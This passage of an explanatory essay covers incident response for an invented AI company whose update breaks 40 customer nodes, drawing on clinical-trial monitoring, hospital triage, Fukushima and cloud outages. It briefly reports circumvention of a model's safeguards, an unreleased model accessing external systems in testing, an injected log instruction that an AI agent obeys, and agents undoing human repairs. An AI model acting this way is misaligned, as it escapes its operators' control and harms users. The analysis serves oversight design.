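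Another reason to have several people approve a restart is that one tired reviewer may give in when customers complain and managers ask when service will resume. The group could include the commander, the person who tested the repair and, for the pharmacy's node, the pharmacy's manager.

A slow restart does harm too. If the three approvers are asleep, each hour spent finding them costs $100,000. Agreeing on the criteria beforehand helps, because the approvers then only have to check the results. Aviation works partly like this. An airline could fly an A320 again as soon as it had carried out the approved repair, without waiting for a committee to discuss each aircraft. The emergency order had skipped full consultation, but changing the approved repair took longer. EASA published a draft in April 2026 that accepted newer versions of the computer, took comments for two weeks and issued the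 final text, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), in July. Separating a fast stop from a slower change of rules has worked there, though this is one case and a regulator is not an on-call reviewer.

If one reviewer can stop every node, so can anyone who steals that reviewer's password. The reviewer's account should therefore be able to stop nodes but not restart or alter them, and each use should immediately alert the commander. The company also has to accept honest mistakes, as the navy did with sailors who stopped flight operations, because a reviewer who expects blame for a false alarm will wait for more evidence than the threshold requires.

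Governments can also hold halt authority. The order to Anthropic came in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards to find software flaws, and replied that other public models could find the same flaws. In terms of the halting rule, the company was arguing that B was close to zero, so no value of p could justify the halt. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

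The argument is strong for the technique that Anthropic examined, but the government may have been worried about what people would find next. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a way around all of a model's safeguards. Fable 5 is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company considers better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In that case, B depends on how likely someone was to find a way around all the safeguards in the following weeks, and neither Anthropic nor the government published an estimate.

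## Review committees when cases arrive together

A reviewer can stop the hypothetical fleet within minutes, but some decisions that follow are too serious for one person. The company has to decide whether the pharmacy's assistant may keep answering questions about doses, whether to abandon the new version, and what to do if the repair passes only some of its tests. These decisions go to the review committee because they are hard to reverse or because the people running the service have a stake in the outcome.

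Committees are slow mostly for good reasons. A quorum stops two or three members from committing the company to a decision on their own. Members want written evidence, which somebody has to collect while the responders are still busy. Independence means excluding the people who built or approved the update, although they usually understand it best. Discussion also takes time, but it lets one member point out something the others missed before they vote.

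The committee may not be able to meet at 02:00. Suppose it has seven members and a quorum of five, and each member has a 60% chance of answering the phone at night. The chance of reaching a quorum is then 42%.

### Forty hearings or one

A customer whose service depends on the verdict can reasonably expect a 30-minute hearing. Forty hearings take 20 hours, so a committee that sits for six hours a day hears the last four customers on the fourth day.

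If the reviewers have already formed a cluster, the committee can instead spend an hour on the update and then hear each exception separately for 30 minutes. With five exceptions, this takes three and a half hours. With *e* exceptions, it takes 60 + 30*e* minutes, which is quicker than 40 separate hearings as long as fewer than 38 customers need their own hearing.

A grouped hearing can miss a customer with a different fault. Suppose three of the remaining 35 nodes don't belong in the group, and members check by reading five of the 35 files at random. They have a 62% chance of picking none of the three. Even if they read 15, the chance is 17%. Asking every customer when the trouble began, and whether the description of the fault fits, would probably find more of them for less work.

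It can also miss differences in harm among customers whose assistants have the same fault. One repair fixes the hotel's and the pharmacy's assistants, but the hotel still has to honour bookings for rooms that don't exist, and the pharmacy still has to find the patients who got bad advice.

Grouping cases also concentrates mistakes. If the committee misjudges 10% of cases, 40 independent hearings produce four wrong verdicts on average and almost never more than ten. A single verdict on all 40 has the same average error, but a 10% chance of being wrong about every case. In practice the difference is smaller, because the same seven people hearing 40 similar cases in a row would tend to repeat their mistakes.

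### How clinical trials watch many hospitals

Medical researchers have the most developed system for reviewing cases as a group. A large clinical trial tests one treatment at many hospitals, and a data monitoring committee reviews the combined results while the trial is running.

Suppose 40 hospitals each give a new drug to 25 patients and the usual treatment to 25 others, and the drug doubles the death rate from 4% to 8%. A typical hospital has two deaths in one group and one in the other, which no doctor there would find alarming. The committee sees the combined results, with 80 deaths among 1,000 patients in one group and 40 among 1,000 in the other. If the treatments were equally safe, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 6,000 trials.

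Usually only the committee and one or two statisticians may see these comparisons. *Antiretroviral effect of lovastatin on HIV-1-infected individuals without highly active antiretroviral therapy*, the protocol for a trial of a cholesterol drug, gives a single statistician access to the full database. That statistician reports results by treatment group only to a board of three independent experts. Doctors who saw an early lead for one treatment might stop enrolling patients or treat the two groups differently. An AI company has a similar reason to keep early results from the team that built the update, because that team may want to explain away a bad first day.

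The committee normally advises whoever makes the final decision. In *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, a study of whether treating a yeast infection prevents premature births, the committee checks the quality of the data, watches for harm and considers new evidence from other trials. It can recommend ending recruitment, but the trial's steering group decides. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, recommends specifying in advance who sees the interim results and who makes the final decision to stop. AI companies could settle both points before a release with very little effort.

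Clinical trials have two advantages that the hypothetical company lacked at 02:00. They have a comparison group, whereas the faulty update went to every node at once. The hospitals in a trial also treat the same disease and measure the same outcome, so it makes sense to combine their results.

With 40 customers, a total can hide a serious local fault. The fleet normally gives about 20 pieces of bad medical advice a day in 10,000 conversations. If an update raises the pharmacy's rate from 0.2% to 2%, its daily count goes from 0.5 to 5 and the fleet's from 20 to 24.5, which is within normal daily variation. The problem is clear at once from the pharmacy's own figures, because a count that averages 0.5 a day reaches five by chance on only about one day in 5,800. The committee therefore needs figures for each customer as well as the total. If it checks all 40 customers' counts against a limit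 of five every day, it will get a false alarm about every 145 days.

### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

Trial statisticians express a difference between two groups as z, the difference divided by its standard error. If the treatments are equally good and a committee looks at the results once, there is a 5% chance that z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the committee looks several times and stops the trial whenever z passes either limit, the chance of stopping by mistake is higher than 5%, because z could pass a limit by chance at any of those looks.

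Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the false-alarm rate is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Software companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a product. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that unadjusted checks raised the false-alarm rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. A company that tests 50 harmless updates a year, with five looks at each, would conclude that about seven had made a difference.

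The remedy is to demand a larger z at each look. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* compares three well-known sets of boundaries for a trial in which the committee looks after every fifth of the data. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary for look *k* of five is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

The table gives the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole trial, next to the unadjusted rule.

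| Look | Unadjusted | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | About 2 | 2.04 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are popular because they make it very hard to stop early and leave the final threshold close to 1.96. Extra looks therefore add little to the maximum sample size. In the software comparison, a single interim look increased it by at most 3.8%.

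The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, sponsored by the US government, is a well-known example of a trial that stopped early. In it, 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack received propranolol or a placebo, and the trial's committee planned seven looks at the data. David DeMets and colleagues described the decision to stop in *Statistical Aspects of Early Termination in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (1984). At the second look, in October 1979, the z statistic was 2.24. An unadjusted rule would have ended the trial then, but the O'Brien–Fleming boundary for that look was 3.86. By the sixth look, in October 1981, z had reached 2.82 and the boundary had fallen to 2.23. The trial stopped nine months early, with deaths at 7.2% in the propranolol group and 9.8% in the placebo group.

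Propranolol saved lives, so stopping the trial earlier would have been better for the patients on placebo, but the committee could not have known that in 1979. An early lead often disappears, and a trial stopped on weak evidence may not persuade other doctors to change their treatment.

An AI company has less need to persuade anyone, so these boundaries can make it wait too long to act on a harmful update. Suppose the invented company gives an update to 20 nodes, leaves the other 20 alone, and compares the two halves each evening for five days. If the number of bad answers is *a* in one half and *b* in the other, z is roughly (a − b)/√(a + b).

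| Evening | Bad answers so far, updated half | Bad answers so far, other half | z | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 2.54 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 67 | 30 | 3.76 | 2.63 |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the committee withdraws the update on the third evening. Under Pocock's flat boundary of 2.41, which has the same overall false-alarm rate, it withdraws the update on the first evening and avoids 22 extra bad answers. However, Pocock's rule is worse at detecting a small difference that becomes clear only at the end. When the harm is to users, withdrawing earlier is usually worth that disadvantage.

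Trials also leave room for judgement about safety. *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, a study of antibiotics for premature babies, requires z to pass 3.66 in either direction to stop at the first look, but its board may also recommend stopping for an unexpected safety problem. The lovastatin protocol sets numerical limits for benefit and leaves safety to the board's discretion. An example in the SPIRIT guideline also lets a trial continue after its results have crossed a boundary. A boundary is therefore an agreed point at which the committee must decide whether to stop, and the disadvantages of halting still matter.

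### Hospital triage committees

Data monitoring committees rarely have to choose which hospital gets help, but during the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals prepared to choose which patients would get a ventilator if there were too few. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that 15 of 26 state guidelines recommended a triage committee separate from the doctors treating the patients. Its members might be intensive-care doctors, senior nurses and ethicists. The other 11 guidelines did not specify who should decide.

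The states gave three reasons for the separation. A committee can be more objective, doctors do not have to act against their own patients, and the decision distresses bedside staff less. These reasons matter most when a hospital takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, a possibility that 22 of the guidelines discussed. A reviewer who has spent an hour with the hotel's staff faces a milder version of the doctor's conflict if the pharmacy then needs the same specialist.

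Committees that use the same rules reach similar but not identical results. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, teams worked through simulated cases in sessions that averaged 56 minutes. The teams ranked patients similarly but differed more often in their reasons. Many members did not know the guidelines in detail despite some training, and colleagues had to correct their readings of the criteria. Some disagreements were reasonable, because one hospital could give a treatment on an ordinary ward that another could give only in intensive care.

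The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of committee, because two committees that each apply their own rule perfectly could still give a ventilator to different people. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two proposed rules to the records of 40,439 admissions in which patients had received a ventilator. Both rules used a score of how badly the patient's organs were failing. New York State's rule gave the lowest priority to 9% of the admissions, and a rule by the ethicists Douglas White and Bernard Lo gave it to 4%. Only 1.6% were in the lowest group under both rules, or about one in seven of those that either rule placed there. Of the patients whom White and Lo's rule placed last, 56% survived to leave hospital.

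A committee can apply a rule consistently and still be unfair. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues reported in 2021 that the organ-failure score overestimated deaths among Black patients, so a committee that used it faithfully would have given some of them too low a priority. In April 2020, Alabama withdrew a plan that could have denied ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities, after complaints to the federal health department. A company that ranks nodes by number of complaints could make a similar mistake, because some groups of users complain less than others when an assistant fails them.

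In hospitals, the shortage was clear. *Simulating crisis triage* modelled rationing in a New York hospital system with 263 ventilators. Rationing began when demand passed 95% of the supply and ended after two consecutive days of surplus. The invented company's committee can hear 12 cases in a six-hour day, so it could adopt emergency procedures when more than 11 are waiting and drop them after two days with spare hearing time. With a rule like this, staff would not have to debate during an incident whether the situation is exceptional.

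### What AI companies publish

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, mainly before a release. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive names) appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group makes recommendations to leadership, which makes the final decision. Leadership can also act without the group, so members cannot block a decision by delaying it.

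The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision, but only the board itself can reverse it. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, adds that the committee can require the company to reduce a risk.

In an emergency, staff can request a "fast track" for a report to the group, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The chair also makes any final decision the group needs, so decisions are quick and an absent member can't delay them. But leadership chooses its advisers and may overrule them, which leaves the board as the main check. The framework's rules on decision-making set no deadline for the board to act, and they cover how to speed up one urgent report but not how to rank several.

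OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers incidents more directly. Staff detect a possible incident, assess its severity, investigate and contain it, and decide whether the law requires a report. The detailed procedures are in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the framework does not reproduce. The framework has no rules for simultaneous incidents, though the plan may.

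The framework's definition of severe risk would matter a great deal in a fleet-wide failure. Severe risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from "a single incident". If a shared fault caused two deaths at each of 40 nodes, the 80 deaths would pass the threshold if counted as one incident, but not if each node counted as a separate incident. The framework has no rule for choosing between these counts.

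Both documents may change soon. OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic has revised its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic gave the main decisions to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised exercises for emergencies such as having to restrict a model already in use.

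In the second half of 2026, both companies began arranging for embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside the company with access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company. METR's team conducted about 15 staff interviews over eleven weeks and accepted no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic still redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's published report.

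OpenAI's assessors have narrower terms. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access during the six-week project. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

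Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that a team of six from another assessor has four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

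In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, similarly objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

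These projects are scheduled studies of training, evaluation and monitoring. A committee can use them to learn how reliable its monitors are before an incident, but none of the published assignments includes judging live cases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

### A committee for the invented company

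The rules below are one way for the invented company to combine the trial committee's view of the whole fleet with the hospital committee's distance from individual customers.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Duty subgroup | Three members are always on call, and any two can close or restrict nodes |
| Full review | The whole committee meets within 24 hours of an emergency decision |
| Cluster docket | One hearing covers the shared cause, then exceptions follow in order of danger to people |
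| Local members | A person from the customer joins that customer's hearing to supply facts, without a vote |
| Conflicts of interest | Nobody votes on an update that they built, approved or sold |
| Written dissent | Members write down their verdicts before the discussion, and a safety objection goes to the board the same day |

The duty subgroup solves the problem of the missing quorum. If each on-call member answers 95% of the time, the chance of reaching two of the three is over 99%, compared with the 42% chance of reaching five of seven. But the other members may simply accept what the subgroup has already done, so they should write their verdicts before they hear its reasons.

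If a closed fleet loses $100,000 an hour, waiting 24 hours for the full committee costs $2.4 million, so the subgroup also needs the power to let nodes reopen in stages when they meet criteria the committee has already approved. An investigation can take longer than 24 hours. Anthropic once needed more than a week to confirm the cause of a bug. The full review will therefore often have to decide without a known cause and set a date to look again. If later reviews keep testing the same data, they need the stricter thresholds that trials use.

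The company also has to decide what happens if the committee misses its deadline. The wildfire agencies count a member who can't be reached as approving, which works for sending a crew to a fire. Here the same rule could reopen a dangerous assistant because nobody answered. It is safer to leave the nodes closed and pass the case to the board.

If 25 customers ask for their own hearings and all get them, the committee's total hearing time rises from three and a half hours to thirteen and a half. One member could instead spend five minutes reading each written request. This would take about two hours for 25 requests and could be done during the main hearing. If five requests are justified, the total falls back to three and a half hours. The member should give a reason for each refusal, so that a customer with a different fault can point out the mistake.

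Local members have useful knowledge, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Only the pharmacy's manager knows which patients rely on the help line at night, and the manager also wants the pharmacy to come first. Withholding the vote from local members follows the hospitals' reasoning, but it causes problems when the committee misunderstands a local fact, as a triage team would if it assumed that every ward had the same equipment. The manager should see the written decision and have a few minutes to correct the facts before it takes effect, unless the delay would be dangerous.

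Conflict rules can leave the committee without a quorum. If three of the seven members approved the update, only four can vote on it, which is too few for the committee to meet. The company needs at least one trained substitute, and preferably more in case someone is ill or asleep. Outside assessors could serve, but one who judged the same update safe last month also has a reputation to protect, and one who depends on the company for future access may hesitate to vote against the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a committee's substitutes need similar rules.

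Written dissent takes a few minutes and preserves a warning that the majority may have been wrong to reject, but it works only if members are not afraid to use it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told OpenAI's oversight bodies that their dismissal from its safety staff had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This account comes from three people in a dispute with their employer, but it describes a problem that a dissent form can't solve, because members who fear for their jobs will leave it blank. Giving members fixed terms and letting only the board remove them would offer some protection.

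The company can't look up which of these designs has worked best. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents from three public databases, but it classified what organisations reportedly did, not whether it reduced harm. The company therefore has to compare the designs in a rehearsal. It could give two panels the same 40 invented case files, with three unrelated faults hidden among them, and record how many faults each panel finds, how far their rankings agree and how long they take. The hidden faults are needed because two panels can agree with each other and both be wrong.

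Part of the rehearsal should begin with an unannounced call at 02:00. OpenAI's framework gives safety drills a lower priority than before, in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts can reveal weaknesses in a model, but they don't test how many of the seven committee members can be reached at night.

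## Reserve staff and tools that keep working when the nodes fail

Reaching people at 02:00 helps only if enough of them answer and their tools still work. A company that plans for a fleet-wide failure therefore needs enough capacity to handle every node failing at once, and its response must not depend on whatever has failed. The best-known case of too little capacity for simultaneous failures happened at a Japanese nuclear plant.

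### Fukushima Daiichi

Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors, three of them running, when an earthquake cut its connection to the grid on 11 March 2011. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. One generator at unit 6 survived, and staff later used it for unit 5 too, but units 1 to 4 had no AC power. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so operators couldn't read the instruments. Workers took batteries out of cars to power a few gauges.

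The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, directed the work on all six units from one emergency centre. Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps, but it largely stopped working when the power failed. Japan's government investigation found that staff at the emergency centre believed for hours that this system was still working. While the fuel in unit 1 was overheating and melting, Yoshida was more worried about unit 2, whose condition nobody could confirm.

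Workers had to share equipment among the units, and explosions at one unit damaged repairs at another. The plant had three fire engines, but the tsunami had wrecked one, and another was cut off by blocked roads. On 12 March, a hydrogen explosion at unit 1 damaged a power cable that workers had just connected. On 14 March, an explosion at unit 3 damaged the fire engines and hoses that workers had prepared for unit 2. All three reactors that had been running melted down. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that the plant's accident planning had not considered several reactors failing together.

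Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, had the same owner and went through the same earthquake, but it flooded less. One power line survived, so its operators could still read their instruments. In *How the Other Fukushima Plant Survived* (2014), Ranjay Gulati, Charles Casto and Charlotte Krontiris describe how about 200 workers laid nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand. The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, first sent the cable towards unit 2, then switched to unit 1 when the pressure there rose faster. Both plants had too few people to do every job at once, but Masuda could tell from the instruments which job was most urgent.

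The NRC changed what US plants had to plan for in March 2012, when it asked each of them to assess its staffing and communications for an event that cuts the power to every reactor on the site and blocks the roads. Under the industry's guide to this assessment, plants assume that the night shift has to manage alone at first, because nobody can reach the site for six hours and access stays difficult until 24 hours after the event.

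The NRC also ordered plants to prepare a response in three phases. Staff first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. Under the industry's guidelines, each site keeps one set per reactor plus a spare. Later, heavier equipment arrives from shared depots in Memphis and Phoenix, with a target delivery time of 24 hours. Each depot has five sets, so four are ready while one is in maintenance. The depots are about 2,000 kilometres apart, so one earthquake or flood is very unlikely to reach both.

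No accident like Fukushima has tested these arrangements. The planning method is still worth copying, because planners start from the worst case and check whether the people already present can do every necessary task in time. The invented company has never done this check for its six reviewers.

### How large a reserve

The company needs 20 reviewers to start all 40 cases within 20 minutes, which is 14 more than the six on duty. Keeping six on duty at every hour takes about 25 full-time reviewers, so 19 are off duty at 02:00. If each has a 60% chance of answering the phone, about 11 will answer, and the chance that at least 14 will is 16%. The company would have to call 28 people to have a 90% chance of reaching 14.

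Paying people to be on call is more reliable. If 95% of them answer, a list of 16 gives a 96% chance of getting at least 14. But 16 of the 19 off-duty reviewers would then be on call every night, which few would accept for long. The company would do better to train engineers and customer-support staff to do first reviews, so that a larger group can share the on-call nights.

Reserves also need time to log in. If 14 people start ten minutes after the failure, the last case starts at 02:30, which misses the 20-minute target by ten minutes. With the six reviewers alone, it would start at 04:00.

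### Mutual aid

Fire departments and electricity companies agree to lend each other crews, which lets each keep a smaller reserve. Fire crews have to arrive quickly, so they come mostly from nearby departments, which often face the same weather. On 8 November 2018, the Woolsey fire started near Los Angeles within half an hour of another fire close by and hours after the Camp fire began destroying the town of Paradise in northern California. Commanders at Woolsey struggled to get engines because they were already at other fires.

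Power lines can take days to repair, so utilities can draw on partners much further away. After Hurricane Sandy hit the north-eastern United States in October 2012, tens of thousands of workers came from across the US and Canada. But the storm had damaged several regions at once, and the industry's regional groups competed for the same crews. In 2013 the utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, set up a national process for dividing crews between regions.

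The table shows the same problem for five AI companies with 40 nodes each. It gives the time in minutes until the last review starts, assuming every reviewer can handle any company's cases.

| Arrangement | One company's fleet fails | All five fleets fail |
|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers each, no sharing | 120 | 120 |
| Six reviewers each, shared | 20 | 120 |
| Three reviewers each, shared | 40 | 260 |

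A shared pool helps a lot when one fleet fails but not when all five do. It becomes harmful if the companies cut their own staff because they have the pool, as in the last row.

Reviewers can log in from anywhere, so when an AI company chooses a partner to lend it reserve reviewers, shared suppliers matter more than distance. A partner that rents the same model from the same cloud will probably be busy at the same time. A partner with a different model is more likely to be free, but its reviewers know less about the fault. They could still answer customers, switch nodes to their fixed notice and keep the record while the company's own reviewers diagnose the fault.

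### Responders who lose their own tools

Extra people are little help if they can't get into the system. On 4 October 2021, Facebook and the company's other services were unreachable for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained that a command issued during routine maintenance had disconnected all its data centres from each other, and that a program that should have blocked the command had a bug.

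The address servers that the rest of the internet uses to find Facebook's services then made themselves unreachable. Each server does this when it loses contact with the data centres, because that usually means its own connection is faulty. This is a safe default for a single location, but every location did it at once.

Facebook's engineers lost many of the internal tools they would normally use to investigate. Their out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one is down, had failed too. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to get in and change anything. It still considered the security worthwhile, because it needs that protection every day and rarely needs a fast physical repair.

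Microsoft had a similar weakness. Its Azure Portal, the web page where customers manage their Microsoft systems, relied on Azure Front Door, a service that delivers web traffic from more than 210 locations (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025). When Front Door began to fail at 07:50 UTC on 9 October 2025, many customers had trouble reaching the page they would use to respond. The public status page carried no notice until 10:01. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) shows that staff did not route the portal around Front Door until 11:59.

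At 19:39 that evening, staff moved the portal's traffic back to Front Door, and the portal failed again within four minutes, according to Microsoft's second *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025). On 29 October, a faulty configuration change disrupted Front Door for nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025), and the portal was among the services affected.

Status pages and instructions can fail in the same way. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, Google posted its first public notice about an hour late because the outage had also disabled its status page, according to Google's account, which the company Ventrata reposted. GitLab, a software company that uses Google's cloud, couldn't open its staff handbook. GitLab's *Incident Review* says the team communicated through Slack and a separate incident platform instead.

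Some shared dependencies are much harder to spot. Microsoft runs separate clouds for China and for the US government, each with its own access keys. On 8 December 2025, an automatic process replaced a key in the Chinese cloud before the software that used it was ready, so customers there had trouble managing their systems. The government cloud failed in the same way later that day. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that both keys dated from the same day in February and had the same wrong setting, so two independent timers ran out within hours of each other. Engineers had discussed the risk to other clouds but didn't yet understand the fault well enough to prevent the second failure.

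Two weeks later, Microsoft's service for granting temporary administrator rights had errors for more than ten hours. Many companies use such a service so that nobody holds dangerous permissions permanently. An engineer who needed those rights to reverse an update that day might not have got them. The invented company's stop control therefore needs a login that doesn't depend on the usual approval service.

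To begin a response, the company only needs to be able to stop nodes, reach people and know which version each node runs, so it doesn't have to duplicate everything. A small stop control on another cloud, a chat service from another supplier and a daily copy of the contact and version lists would be enough, as long as someone checks that they are separate.

Running backups on older configuration can also help. Microsoft now keeps an isolated set of servers for its critical services, and the first services it moved there run on configuration that is a day old. Problems from a bad change can therefore show up elsewhere for a day before the change reaches the backup. A day is too short for slow faults. The change that caused the administrator-rights service to fail reached that service's busiest servers about 58 hours before customers noticed anything.

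### AI agents in triage

AI agents, which are models that can independently search logs and use other tools, could supply much of the missing capacity. Amazon uses them to investigate alarms about Kiro, its AI coding tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning about a model whose answers were stalling. An agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with its evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and typed a one-sentence decision.

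Nearly all of the agents' actions (96.9%) only read data. When a judgement is unclear, the system queries models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. The agents also share a tracker, so if ten of them detect the same fault, the team responsible for it gets one ticket instead of ten. A shared tracker would have helped the reviewers at 02:00, who opened six separate investigations of one update.

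Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for failures in the system that tests and releases the company's code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and engineers can correct it as it works. This is only slightly faster than the 18 minutes Adobe's engineers took on services they knew. The larger advantage is that many agents can work at once. If 40 agents each produced an analysis by 02:14 and each analysis took five minutes to check, six reviewers would finish at 02:49 instead of 04:20.

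Both accounts come from companies that sell these agents, and a fast answer can still be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but gives no error rate. The five-minute check may also be less reliable than it sounds. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a 2026 conference talk, Budichenko warns that people tend to approve an AI's suggestions without checking them. Budichenko would trust agents with triage and initial analysis, but not with final decisions or risky actions.

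In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, who works at Anthropic on keeping Claude running, describes the agents' strengths and weaknesses in more detail. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude to investigate a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to a bug that appeared when a request had exactly 22 images, then noticed that about 200 accounts were sending such requests. It found some 4,000 accounts created in the same way and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and stopped investigating.

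Claude was much worse at telling causes from effects. Anthropic's servers save intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for each new word. If they lose these results, they suddenly have far more work, and a graph shows requests and errors rising together. Claude concluded that extra users had caused the errors and recommended more servers, a mistake Palcuie corrected six or seven times. Written instructions fixed this case, but Palcuie expected the same mistake elsewhere.

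Models have improved quickly since the talk in March 2026, which could make Palcuie's other concern more serious. Engineers learn to handle hard incidents by working on easy ones, so if agents take all the easy ones, the people left to deal with a fleet-wide failure will have had less practice.

### When the responder fails too

Some vendors want agents to do more than investigate. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a NeuBird AI product that makes an agent the incident commander and brings in people when it needs their judgement. The article comes from a paid media partner of the event where NeuBird introduced the product, and it gives no failure rate.

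In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) objects to giving agents this much authority. A control system must be complex to handle many different situations, and AI agents can do the job because they are complex. But their complexity also makes the whole system harder for people to understand. Hochstein expects agents to repair most faults successfully until one comes along that they can't handle. They may then make it worse before anyone calls a person, who will have to work out what the agents did as well as what originally went wrong. The agents might also keep undoing the person's repairs.

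Simpler automation has already failed in the way Hochstein predicts. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models had failures for about six hours in its Sweden Central region. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that a surge of traffic had used up the available network connections. An automatic check treated the lost connections as a sign of unhealthy servers and restarted the servers, which left fewer to carry the load. Engineers tried adding capacity for hours, but the service began to recover only when they changed the check.

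A company can reduce this risk by giving agents read-only access, as Kiro largely does, or by limiting each agent to one attempted repair before it has to call someone. The commander also needs a single switch that stops all the agents, and a list of everything they have changed.

Using the same model for the nodes and the responder adds further problems, the simplest being that both can be unavailable at once. If the fleet fails for five hours every 200 days and the responder fails with it, the responder misses every fleet-wide failure despite being available 99.9% of the time. Palcuie's job at Anthropic includes repairing Claude when Claude is down. Kiro's investigator runs on Kiro's command-line tool, which sends its requests through the service under investigation. A complete outage would presumably stop the investigator too, unless the team has given it another route.

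A responder that still works may share the nodes' flaw. If the update has made the model misread dates, an agent on the same version could read the hotel's wrong booking and miss the error. An attack can also spread from the nodes to the responder. Budichenko describes how an attacker can get a malicious instruction written into a log, which an AI agent then reads and obeys while investigating.

The company could keep the responder on the version from before the update, which would protect it against faults the update introduced but not against older ones. A model from another vendor gives better protection against outages, although different models often make the same mistakes. The company would still need tools that work without a model, such as a count of reports or a list of which nodes received the update. At 02:00, the count and the list would probably have been enough for someone to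 suspect the update.

### Agents that leave safety to each other

Using many agents at once can create a problem that none of them has alone. In a 1968 experiment on diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening too.

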